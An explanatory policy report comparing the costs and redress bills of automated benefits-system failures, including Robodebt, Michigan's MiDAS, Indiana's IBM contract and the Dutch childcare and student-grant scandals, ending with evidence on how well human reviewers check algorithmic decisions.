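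The number of phone calls is probably a better guide. HMRC handled over 22,500 between August 2025 and February 2026, almost one for every enquiry. It couldn't tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume, so nobody can calculate even the simplest part of the harm, which is how much income HMRC withheld and for how long.

At the pilot's rates, finding 75,000 ineligible claims would mean stopping payments to about 47,000 eligible families. Even if the calculation included these families' losses, the harm and handling costs would have to average nearly £2,200 per family to reduce the return from the expected 14:1 to the 3:1 minimum. Some families may have suffered that much harm, but a typical short suspension probably did less. The minimum therefore gives claimants little protection when the expected return is so high.

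Two safeguards would together have cost less than 5% of the £60 million saved, or at most about £190 for each eligible family whose payments stopped. Paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month while HMRC waited for replies would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money. Checking employment first would have cost about £1 million, at the £40 per review assumed in the worked example. HMRC has used both safeguards since the second rollout began.

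## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to June 2020, cost the government more than twice what it saved, whereas HMRC's child benefit checks may still pay for themselves. Both schemes relied on data matching, not machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's central rule, income averaging, was inaccurate and unlawful.

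### How averaging created a debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings that claimants had declared with the totals that employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the claimant to explain why online. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), if the claimant didn't reply, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. That period was often the whole year, even for people who had worked only part of it.

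Suppose, with invented figures and simplified benefit rules, that a casual warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, correctly declares no earnings, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights.

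| While she was claiming | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt with the 10% penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Her employer might have gone out of business.

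Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns a steady wage throughout the period. Before Robodebt, officers used it fairly rarely, usually with the claimant's agreement or after looking for better evidence.

### How removing the checks produced the saving

Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. They read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Reviewing them all at the old pace would have taken 43 years. Human Services forecast that these reviews would bring in A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 each, so it couldn't afford to have an officer spend days on every case. It also left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

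Averaging saved staff time and also allowed the department to charge people who never replied. Before Robodebt, an officer who couldn't reach a claimant had to get evidence from somewhere else, but the software needed only the employer's total. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of claimants didn't respond, far more than officials had assumed in the budget, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). By late January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to charge 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

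About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. In 2017 the department added a manual step before averaging, and only about 52% of the people it wrote to under the revised process were charged. It made other changes at the same time, so the manual step may not explain the whole fall, but the difference suggests that a good part of the forecast depended on not checking cases closely.

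Officials also forecast large debts among hundreds of thousands of unreviewed mismatches, but a mismatch didn't always mean an overpayment. Officers had already picked out the most promising files for each year, and the Royal Commission concluded that these had probably yielded most of the money.

### What ministers approved in 2015

Officials had a rough savings figure before they had a costing. In November 2014 a general manager at Human Services emailed colleagues that savings over four years would "likely approach $1b". The email appears in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission. A month later, a draft of the proposal put the number of reviews at 866,857 but still had x's in place of the savings figure. The estimate was A$1.2 billion in February 2015 and A$1.1 billion in the version that went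 to a Cabinet committee in March.

The government announced the scheme in May 2015 as the largest part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the figure at A$1.5 billion.

The proposal to ministers did not mention averaging or legal risk. Officials stated in it that they needed no new legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. Yet staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised internally in late 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and its lawyers had warned that an averaged debt might be inconsistent with the legislation.

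The policy staff had also warned that the government could not let averaged debts "reach a tribunal" and would have to investigate fully whenever a claimant asked for a review. Each review would therefore require the manual work that the scheme was meant to avoid. The staff added that the proposal might discourage people from appealing. Fewer appeals would reduce redress costs, but only because mistakes would go uncorrected.

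Ministers approved the spending needed to implement the scheme. In its summary of the inquiry's chapters on costs and the budget process, the Attorney-General's Department mentions no allowance for appeals, refunds or lawsuits. Officials had little reason to include such an allowance, because they had told ministers that there was no legal obstacle.

The Department of Finance examined the proposal and summarised it for the Cabinet committee. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister at the time of the proposal, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that ministers relied on these summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached documents. His portfolio alone had submitted 51 proposals, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments document the basis of their savings assumptions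 and give Finance the evidence, so that it could "properly investigate and test" them. This suggests that Finance could not do this in 2015.

The government then extended the scheme to more years in its 2015 and 2016 mid-year budget updates, and the total forecast grew to A$4.77 billion. Staff had drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of Human Services, but the general manager stopped it from going to her. The Royal Commission could not establish whether she heard the results orally.

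### What the scheme cost

The Royal Commission compared the forecast with the results for the eight financial years from 2014-15 to 2021-22:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Forecast savings | A$4,772m |
| Estimated actual savings | A$406m |
| Estimated total cost | A$971m |
| Net cost | A$565m |

The scheme delivered 8.5% of its forecast savings and returned about 42 cents for each dollar spent. Part of the cost was for staff the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. When the online system failed, Human Services had to bring in many temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries.

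These figures exclude most of the harm to claimants. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the Royal Commission as saying that the wider costs to society were real but that it had not tried to measure them. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

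The cost to the government has since risen. The government settled a class action in November 2020 and paid A$112 million in compensation in 2022. The payments averaged A$280 across about 400,000 people, and Money magazine reports that a quarter of recipients got less than A$50. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024, after evidence from the Royal Commission strengthened their case.

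The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the settlement, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits. The total could reach A$548.5 million. According to the agency's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the claimants' side planned to ask the court to give A$71.25 million of the compensation to the company that had funded the lawsuit, which would leave about A$404 million for claimants.

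Adding the second settlement to the Royal Commission's figures raises the total cost to as much as A$1.52 billion and the net cost to about A$1.11 billion, almost double the 2023 estimate. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money, 13 years after ministers approved a budget package with a five-year savings forecast.

### Why the A$2.4 billion total is misleading

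News reports have put the total at A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of A$1.75 billion in debts refunded or cancelled, A$112 million in compensation from the first settlement and A$548.5 million from the second. The ledger below lists these amounts separately and shows whether each is likely to be part of the Royal Commission's A$971 million.

| Item | Amount | Effect on the government | Part of the A$971m? |
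|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts cancelled | About A$1,005m | Gave up money it was never owed | No |
| Money refunded | A$746m | Returned claimants' own money | Almost certainly not |
| First compensation | A$112m | New payment | Probably |
| Royal Commission | About A$30m budgeted | New spending | Probably |
| Running, repairing and closing the scheme | About A$830m, if the two items above are included | New spending | Yes |
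| Second compensation | A$475m | New payment | No |
| Legal and administration costs of the second settlement | Up to A$73.5m | New spending | No |
| Carrying out the inquiry's recommendations | A$22.1m over four years | New spending | No |

APRA, Australia's financial regulator, gives the Royal Commission's budget in its briefing *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The last figure is from *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, in which Gallagher, Shorten and colleagues also announced A$4.8 million a year in continuing funding.

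The Royal Commission reported that the government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts "amounting in total to $1.751 billion". The larger figure must include the refunds, because the prime minister put all the unlawfully raised debts at A$1.76 billion. Subtracting the refunds leaves A$1,005 million in debts that people had never paid.

More than 70% of the A$2.4 billion therefore consists of debts that should never have existed. When the government cancelled an unpaid debt, it gave up only a saving it had wrongly expected to make, and when it paid a refund, it only returned what it had taken. The total includes these amounts but omits the hundreds of millions spent on running the scheme, so it is more useful as a rough measure of everything that claimants have won than as a measure of cost.

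The Royal Commission's outline of its report helps to show what the A$971 million includes. The report's chapter on economic costs covers administration, outside experts, the inquiries (including the Commission's own) and the class action. The A$971 million can't include the second settlement, because the government agreed to it two years after the report.

The chapter also covers the cost of cancelling debts, but its total of A$971 million is too small to include the full value of those debts. It probably excludes the refunds as well. If it included A$746 million of refunds, A$112 million of compensation and A$30 million for the inquiry, only A$83 million would remain for everything else. At an assumed A$80,000 each, that would pay a thousand workers for about a year, but the scheme ran for almost five years. The Royal Commission probably deducted the refunds from the savings instead.

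Other published figures overlap too. Money magazine lists A$971 million in agency costs, A$1.2 billion in "debt settlement" and A$112 million in compensation. But nestegg's *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn* breaks down the A$1.2 billion into A$721 million of refunds, A$398 million of dropped debts and the same A$112 million in compensation. Adding up the magazine's list would therefore count the compensation twice, and probably three times.

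### Would better costing have stopped it?

If officials had foreseen the scheme's full cost of A$1.52 billion, including the second settlement, but had kept their forecast of A$4.77 billion in savings, the savings would still have been 3.1 times the costs. That ratio would just have passed the British government's usual 3:1 test. Adding the missing costs would probably not have stopped the scheme, because the larger mistake was in the savings forecast.

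Testing the accuracy of averaging might not have stopped the scheme either. In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. But a departmental memo from that December estimated that averaging increased debts by only about 13% overall. If the A$1.1 billion forecast was based on averaged debts, correcting it would have reduced it to about A$970 million, and the scheme would still have looked profitable even though many individual debts were wrong.

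The law affected the saving much more. A government has to repay money it had no legal power to demand, even if its estimates are roughly right on average.

Legality works better as a condition of approval than as a cost to set against the savings. If officials had given illegality a probability, like any other risk, a minister who looked only at the expected return could have approved a scheme that was more likely than not to be illegal. On the figures above, a lawful scheme would have gained about A$3.8 billion (the forecast saving minus the A$971 million cost), while an unlawful one lost A$1.11 billion. The expected return would therefore have been positive at any chance of illegality below 77%. With only half the forecast savings, the threshold would still have been 56%.

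The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that if officials had sought competent, independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, "if at all". That legislation would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, which the Royal Commission thought would certainly have met opposition.

Pressure for savings also makes it doubtful that officials would have estimated the cost of failure properly. The Royal Commission found that the projected savings were a fundamental reason for including the scheme in the budget, although the idea was at an early stage and officials had not tested it adequately. The anti-corruption investigation found that a senior manager had put unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme on an unrealistic timetable and within early cost predictions. If the business case had included a line for failure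 costs, staff under that pressure could have entered a figure low enough for the proposal to proceed.

The two inquiries disagree about how much other departments knew. The Royal Commission concluded that the proposal was likely to mislead Cabinet members who had not followed its development, and criticised Morrison for not asking why the legal advice had changed. The anti-corruption investigation found that the general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services about averaging, and classed this deception as serious corrupt conduct. But it cleared Morrison and reasoned that Finance and the other departments must have known the savings depended on averaging. Some Social Services officials had by then persuaded themselves that the method was lawful.

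A costing would probably have failed because officials would have given the legal problem a low probability, either to avoid drawing attention to it or because they sincerely believed the scheme was lawful. An independent lawyer's opinion would have been less prone to this error, but it would have helped only if ministers saw it.

In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the anti-corruption investigators that it had implemented the first five of the Royal Commission's budget recommendations, which cover legal advice and documenting assumptions. The investigators' list of implemented recommendations doesn't include the sixth, which was to give Finance the evidence behind the figures, although the government had accepted all the recommendations at least in principle.

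Better costing might still have helped indirectly. Anyone estimating the cost of appeals would have had to ask what happened when a claimant challenged an averaged debt, a question that policy staff at Social Services had already answered. Finance might then have asked why the proposal described a process that the people who wrote it could not defend before a tribunal.

A revised forecast could have done more good in early 2017. The Royal Commission later said it believed the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point. Journalists had already published many examples of wrong debts, and in March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaged income alone wasn't enough evidence of a debt. Human Services neither appealed the ruling nor applied it to other claimants. It corrected the cases that tribunals sent back but kept using averages to charge other people until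 November 2019.

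## Other benefits-system failures and who paid for them

Of four other well-documented benefits failures, only Indiana's contract with IBM to modernise its welfare system ended with the supplier paying damages. Taxpayers covered the government's costs in the other three: Michigan's unemployment fraud software, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the Dutch student-grant checks. The amount of automation varied widely, from software that issued fraud accusations automatically to officials enforcing a harsh law. Machine learning was not the main cause of any of the four.

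### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had good reason to want better fraud detection. State auditors estimated that mistakes and missed fraud had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). The University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme, STPP (2024), explains that the agency also owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession.

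Michigan's unemployment agency used a new $52 million system, MiDAS, to produce fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the software's conclusions and that the agency had automatically added large fines. About 40,000 people faced fraud accusations generated without human supervision, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which automated systems caused harm.

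The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to properly notify people accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

News reports give several error rates for MiDAS because they count different cases. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) gives the most common figure, 93%, and counts just over 20,000 wrongly accused people, which implies that reviewers had looked at roughly 22,000 cases. The auditor's figure of 92% covers only findings that people appealed. The agency's full review, completed in August 2017, covered 62,784 findings against 49,910 people and reversed 85% of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).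 That is the best overall figure, though a reversed finding doesn't always mean the payment was correct, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

The agency refunded $20.8 million. Claimants also filed a class action in 2015 over what the Michigan Attorney General (2022) described as the wrongful seizure of pay, tax refunds and other assets. The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. MIRS News reports that the legislature approved the money in a supplementary budget, so the settlement didn't have to come out of the agency's existing funds.

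The settlement excluded most of the people whom MiDAS had accused. Michigan Public (2022) noted that some wrongly accused people could not claim, because the state had to have first taken their money on or after 9 March 2015. The lawyers' list of eligible people had about 8,100 names, so the settlement averaged roughly $2,500 each before legal fees. Bridge Michigan had earlier reported that, among the wider group of people accused, one woman declared bankruptcy and an electrician received a demand for $13,000.

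The refunds and the settlement together cost $40.8 million, more than three-quarters of the price of the software. The total excludes the state's own legal costs and the cost of the staff who reviewed 62,784 findings.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract to overhaul how people applied for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Most reports put its value at $1.3 billion, though Law360 (2012) gives $1.4 billion. IBM was to provide call centres, an online portal and paperless files, according to iTnews' *IBM facing $159m bill over botched govt project*. The project was therefore mainly outsourcing and office automation.

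Indiana noticed the problems much sooner than the other governments. Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM* reports that the state complained to IBM about dozens of issues and ended the contract in 2009, after three years. IBM blamed the recession and the 2008 floods. Both could well have increased applications, but an appeals court held that IBM had not used its opportunities to adjust the contract.

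Recovering the money took another ten years. In 2012 a trial judge rejected the state's entire claim, which then stood at $400 million. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had breached the contract, and a second judge awarded the state $128 million in 2017. But the state owed IBM nearly $50 million for fees and equipment, according to Barnes & Thornburg (2017), the state's law firm. Fortune (2017) put the net award at just over $78 million, about 6% of the contract's value. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the result in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Indiana Court* (2019).

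Even the size of the state's loss was open to dispute. Most of the award, $125 million, was for direct damages. One judge, dissenting in part from the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) ruling, noted that this sum rested on the premise that the system IBM had promised was "essentially the same" as a more expensive "hybrid". If the hybrid was better, part of its extra cost was for an upgrade, not a loss IBM had caused. The governor had already called the new arrangements the most accurate and cost-effective the state had ever had, although he was defending his own decision to cancel.

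The damages went to the state, as IBM's customer. A claimant who lost benefits because of the new system would have needed a separate remedy.

### The all-or-nothing rule in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister apologised for the authority's treatment of parents and reported an advisory committee's findings. In the worst cases, officials stopped payments to a whole group of parents without assessing each one. They then demanded evidence covering a year or more, and cut or refused claims over the slightest irregularity without asking for missing documents.

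The law made the damage worse, because a parent who forgot a signature or paid slightly less than her share of the childcare bill lost the benefit for the entire year. If she had received €10,000 and underpaid her share by €200, she had to return all of it. Poorer families received larger advances, so they had the most to repay.

The committee concluded that ordinary enforcement of the rules had done more harm than the group investigations. The scandal often comes up in discussions of AI because the tax authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose some claims for checks, but better software would not have helped a parent who faced the all-or-nothing rule, no matter how officials had selected her.

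According to the committee, the harm had been visible since the benefits system began in 2005. The highest administrative court did not end the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

### How €500 million became €11.6 billion

In March 2020 the junior minister expected that more than 20,000 parents might qualify for help, at a total cost of about €500 million. The finance minister now estimates the cost at €11.6 billion, 23 times as much, as reported in the Dutch court of audit's latest review (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)*, 2026).

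A larger number of victims explains only a small part of the increase. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents, about 2.2 times the number it first expected. The cost per parent rose more than tenfold, from €25,000 to €265,000. An earlier review, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van Financiën*, divides up an estimate from the end of 2024, which can be set beside the original one:

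| Part of the estimate | March 2020 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and standard compensation | €390m | €1,985m |
| Damages for further losses | No separate amount | €2,552m |
| Help with debts | No separate amount | €1,802m |
| Schemes for children, former partners and others | No separate amount | €1,391m |
| Penalties for late decisions | No separate amount | €157m |
| Finance ministry's administration | €110m | €2,177m |
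| Reserve | No separate amount | €1,414m |
| Total | €500m | €11,479m |

The government raised the standard compensation by promising every recognised parent at least €30,000. Paying that to the original 20,000 parents would have cost €600 million, more than the entire first estimate. A flat payment can save money on casework if people accept it as final, but only 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and declined a full assessment. About 60% of recognised parents received exactly the minimum after their assessment, according to the government's answers in the Dutch lower house's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

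It also extended help to more people and covered more kinds of loss. It has recognised 122,715 children, who receive about €7,000 each on average, and cancelled €1.06 billion that parents owed to public bodies. Unlike the debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme, many of these parents' debts were probably genuine, so the state gave up money it might otherwise have collected.

Damages for further losses, such as missed income, are the least certain part of the estimate. When a news report suggested in May 2024 that the scheme would cost another €5 billion, two MPs asked for a breakdown. De Vries, then the junior minister, replied that the amount was not fixed and that the cabinet still had to decide on a new route for claiming damages (Stultiens, Van Dijk and De Vries, 2024, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). That route has since produced about 1,700 settlements, averaging just over €76,000.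 If the nearly 20,000 parents who had registered by March 2026 received the same average, the payments would total about €1.5 billion. That is within the budget, but later claims could be larger or smaller.

Delay added further costs. The agency handling compensation grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. It also wrongly rejected 14,805 parents at a first check and recognised them only after a full assessment. Courts ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases. The resulting penalties did little to speed it up. In 2025 the highest administrative court concluded that the legal deadline for objections was unrealistically short and gave the agency an extra 60 weeks.

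Spending in 2025 was €1.2 billion below budget, mainly because the agency was slow to settle claims for damages, so most of that money will probably be spent later. By the end of the year the government had spent about €6.9 billion, all from general public funds.

An official who knew the right number of victims could still have missed nearly all of this cost. The first 287 parents to qualify, in late 2019, were due about €14,700 each. At that rate, compensating all 43,753 victims would cost about €645 million, less than 6% of the current estimate. The scandal was unusually severe, and much of the growth came from political decisions to be generous, so the cost of other redress schemes need not grow nearly as fast. But an estimate of redress costs should at least have separate lines for further losses, relatives, administration and delay.

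### Home visits to Dutch students

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who had lied about their address, it used a risk score based on type of education, age and the distance between addresses, according to a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026). Only the scoring was automated; people then visited the students' homes and talked to their neighbours (Erasmus Magazine, *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO*, 2025).

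Students with a non-European migration background tended to get higher scores, so DUO checked them more often. The Dutch privacy regulator considered this indirect discrimination. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reports that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm. Home visits could not replace an evaluation, because a visitor could judge whether one student lived at an address but not whether DUO was visiting some groups far more often than others because of their scores.

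DUO used the method from 2012, after pilots that began in 2009. It stopped in June 2023, when journalists exposed the pattern. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* credits the exposure to the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico, NOS op 3 and the newspaper Trouw.

Over those years, DUO selected nearly 25,000 students for a visit and made about 10,000 of them pay fines or repay the grant. In November 2024 the government decided to reverse all these penalties, at an expected cost of €61 million, or about €6,100 per penalised student. In April 2026 it added €80 million to handle claims for damages, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). The total of €141 million is 2.3 times the original estimate.

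Some of the money will go to people who did break the rules. The education minister accepts this because DUO obtained its evidence unlawfully, which undermines even the correct decisions. A department that multiplies its expected number of wrong flags by the cost of fixing each one would miss the risk of payments to people it flagged correctly.

The government says it drew on lessons from other compensation schemes. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to students who paid a penalty and €500 to those who only had a visit, without waiting for them to apply. Anyone who accepts gives up further claims. Even so, administration will take about €40 million of the €80 million. If everyone eligible accepted the standard offer, including students from the pilots, the payments would total roughly €30 million before interest. The minister expects to finish in 2030, about 18 years after the first penalties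 under the full scheme.

### The bill by payer

| Case | Forecast saving | Amount | Year of figure | What it includes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Missing | $52m | 2024 | Price of MiDAS | State |
| | | $20.8m | 2017 | Refunds | Unemployment agency |
| | | $20m | 2022 | Class action settlement | State budget |
| Indiana | Missing | $1.3bn | 2006 | Ten-year contract, cancelled after three years | State, for the work done |
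| | | $128m | 2017 | Damages for breach of contract | IBM |
| | | Nearly $50m | 2017 | Fees and equipment | State |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Missing | €500m | 2020 | First estimate of compensation and administration | General public funds |
| | | €11.6bn | 2026 | Latest estimate, with damages, debts, relatives and penalties | General public funds |
| Dutch student grants | Missing | €61m | 2025 | Repaid fines and grants | Education budget |
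| | | €80m | 2026 | Damages and their administration | Education budget |

"Missing" means that no forecast was found, though officials may well have made one. Without forecasts, nobody can compare the four systems' results with the predicted ones, as auditors could with the UK child benefit checks.

The table also leaves out the claimants, who paid first in Michigan and the Netherlands. They immediately lost wages, tax refunds or benefits, and those who got money back often waited years. The Dutch childcare scheme tries to measure these losses family by family, which is partly why its total is so much larger than the others. Michigan's total is low partly because few people could claim under the settlement. A small public bill is therefore weak evidence that a failure did little harm.

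The money for both Michigan's settlement and the Dutch childcare scheme came from outside the responsible agency's existing budget, which gives agencies less reason to spend on prevention. Indiana shifted some of its loss to the supplier, but only because it had a contract to enforce and could afford a decade in court. In the other three cases, the main mistakes were public bodies' own decisions, such as issuing fines without a review, and a supplier is much less likely to be liable for those.

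### Why these cases give no failure rate

Four failures can't show how often automated benefits systems fail. The failure rate would be 4% if governments run 100 comparable systems, and 0.2% if they run 2,000. These cases became famous because claimants sued, journalists investigated or parliaments demanded answers, so they probably cost more than a typical failure. Known failures are also an undercount, since some remain hidden for years. A count in 2022 would probably have included the Dutch student checks as a system that worked.

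To calculate a failure rate, researchers need a list of all systems as well as a list of failures. The AI Incident Database lists only failures. Government inventories could supply the total, such as the American tax authority's list of its AI uses or the Dutch government's national register of its high-impact algorithms. Researchers could match such a list with court, complaint and audit records, but they would need an agreed definition of failure and perhaps ten years of follow-up. An inventory limited to AI would miss the fixed rules and data matching behind many of the best-known failures.

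Some automated benefits systems have performed much better. The Dutch tax authority built one for rent and healthcare benefits that served about six million people in 2006. An audit by the Algemene Rekenkamer reports that the share of rent benefit spending that broke the rules fell from 16% in 2005 to 4.5% in 2006, and the share for healthcare benefit fell from 5% to 3.5%. The project had cost €78 million by mid-2007, against an estimate of €38 million. The Dutch benefits service, which also handles childcare benefit, says it has paid more than 99.9% of benefits on time for many years (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025).

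Both results are achievements, but neither measures the kind of error that caused the childcare scandal. A payment can arrive on time and still be an advance that the family later has to return. The audit covered neither childcare benefit nor its separate IT system. And if auditors check only whether spending followed the rules, they will approve a harsh recovery whenever the rules allow it. To find out whether a benefits system works, they would also have to sample the people whose payments it stopped or reclaimed, and check how many had been entitled to the money.

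## Trials of human checking and what it costs

In Michigan, nobody double-checked the software's fraud findings, so an obvious remedy is to pay someone to review each one. How well this protects people depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, and its cost depends on how long each review takes. Experiments on professionals who use algorithmic advice give some idea of how many errors people catch. The best British evidence on staff time comes from trials of AI office assistants, which involve much less serious decisions.

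### How well people correct software

Staff can oversee an AI system by approving each decision, by watching it and stepping in when something looks unusual, or by setting its goals and reviewing the overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approving each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but warns that staff end up rubber-stamping decisions when there are too many cases.

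The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which of the two to hire or lend money to. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

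Participants followed the advice in about 55% of cases with either model. With only two applicants, someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time, so most participants weren't just obeying the software. But they were no more sceptical of the discriminatory model than of the fair one, and their choices did not remove its bias. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

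The professionals had a reason to follow the generic model, because they earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and it was more accurate than the other model, at just over 91% against 85% in the researchers' own tests. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the software. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the Commission's summary, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. It seems safer to conclude only that reviewers are unlikely to correct unfairness if their employer rewards them for something else.

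Other experiments suggest that reviewers may miss the worst mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

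Results are better when staff know things that the software doesn't. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate, sometimes with an algorithm's risk prediction and sometimes without. Giving workers the predictions reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically. Because the trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, it is direct evidence that software can help people. The evidence that people also improve on the software is weaker, since it comes from the researchers' calculations of what full automation would have done.

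A randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University supports the same conclusion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* estimates that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. A benefits officer has a similar advantage if they can look up a second database or phone the employer, but not if they see only the record that triggered the flag.

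These studies measure bias, interventions or injuries, so officials can't use them to estimate the share of errors a reviewer would catch. A real check in HMRC's child benefit pilot gives one rough figure. The employment check, which HMRC later dropped, cleared 527 of the 1,938 eligible people whom the travel data had matched, or 27%, assuming that everyone it cleared was eligible. That is well below the 50% and 80% success rates that Chohlas-Wood assumed for checks on American food benefits, although the tasks are different.

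Even a good measurement of human checking may go out of date if the tool changes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, notes that staff might rely on a tool differently if its rate of wrong flags rose. It recommends that researchers record the software's output and how advisers used it. A department that kept such records could have an expert re-examine a random sample of approved cases to estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss.

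### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that weak oversight can be worse than none. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can do the job. Green thinks the evidence suggests they can't. In his view, the policies then legitimize faulty algorithms by making officials and the public feel safe without fixing the software, and they let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

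Suppose a department proposes a system that is wrong about four of every ten people it flags. Ministers might reject it if it stopped payments automatically, but approve it if the business case promised that an officer would review every flag. If the officers catch only half the wrong flags, the promise of review has helped win approval for a system that still harms two of every ten people it flags. When complaints arrive, the supplier can say the department made the final decision, and the department can blame the officers.

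Workload makes this more likely. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Governments still turn to human review as a safeguard. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says it is quickly becoming the default answer in American policy on public-sector AI, and that the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny.

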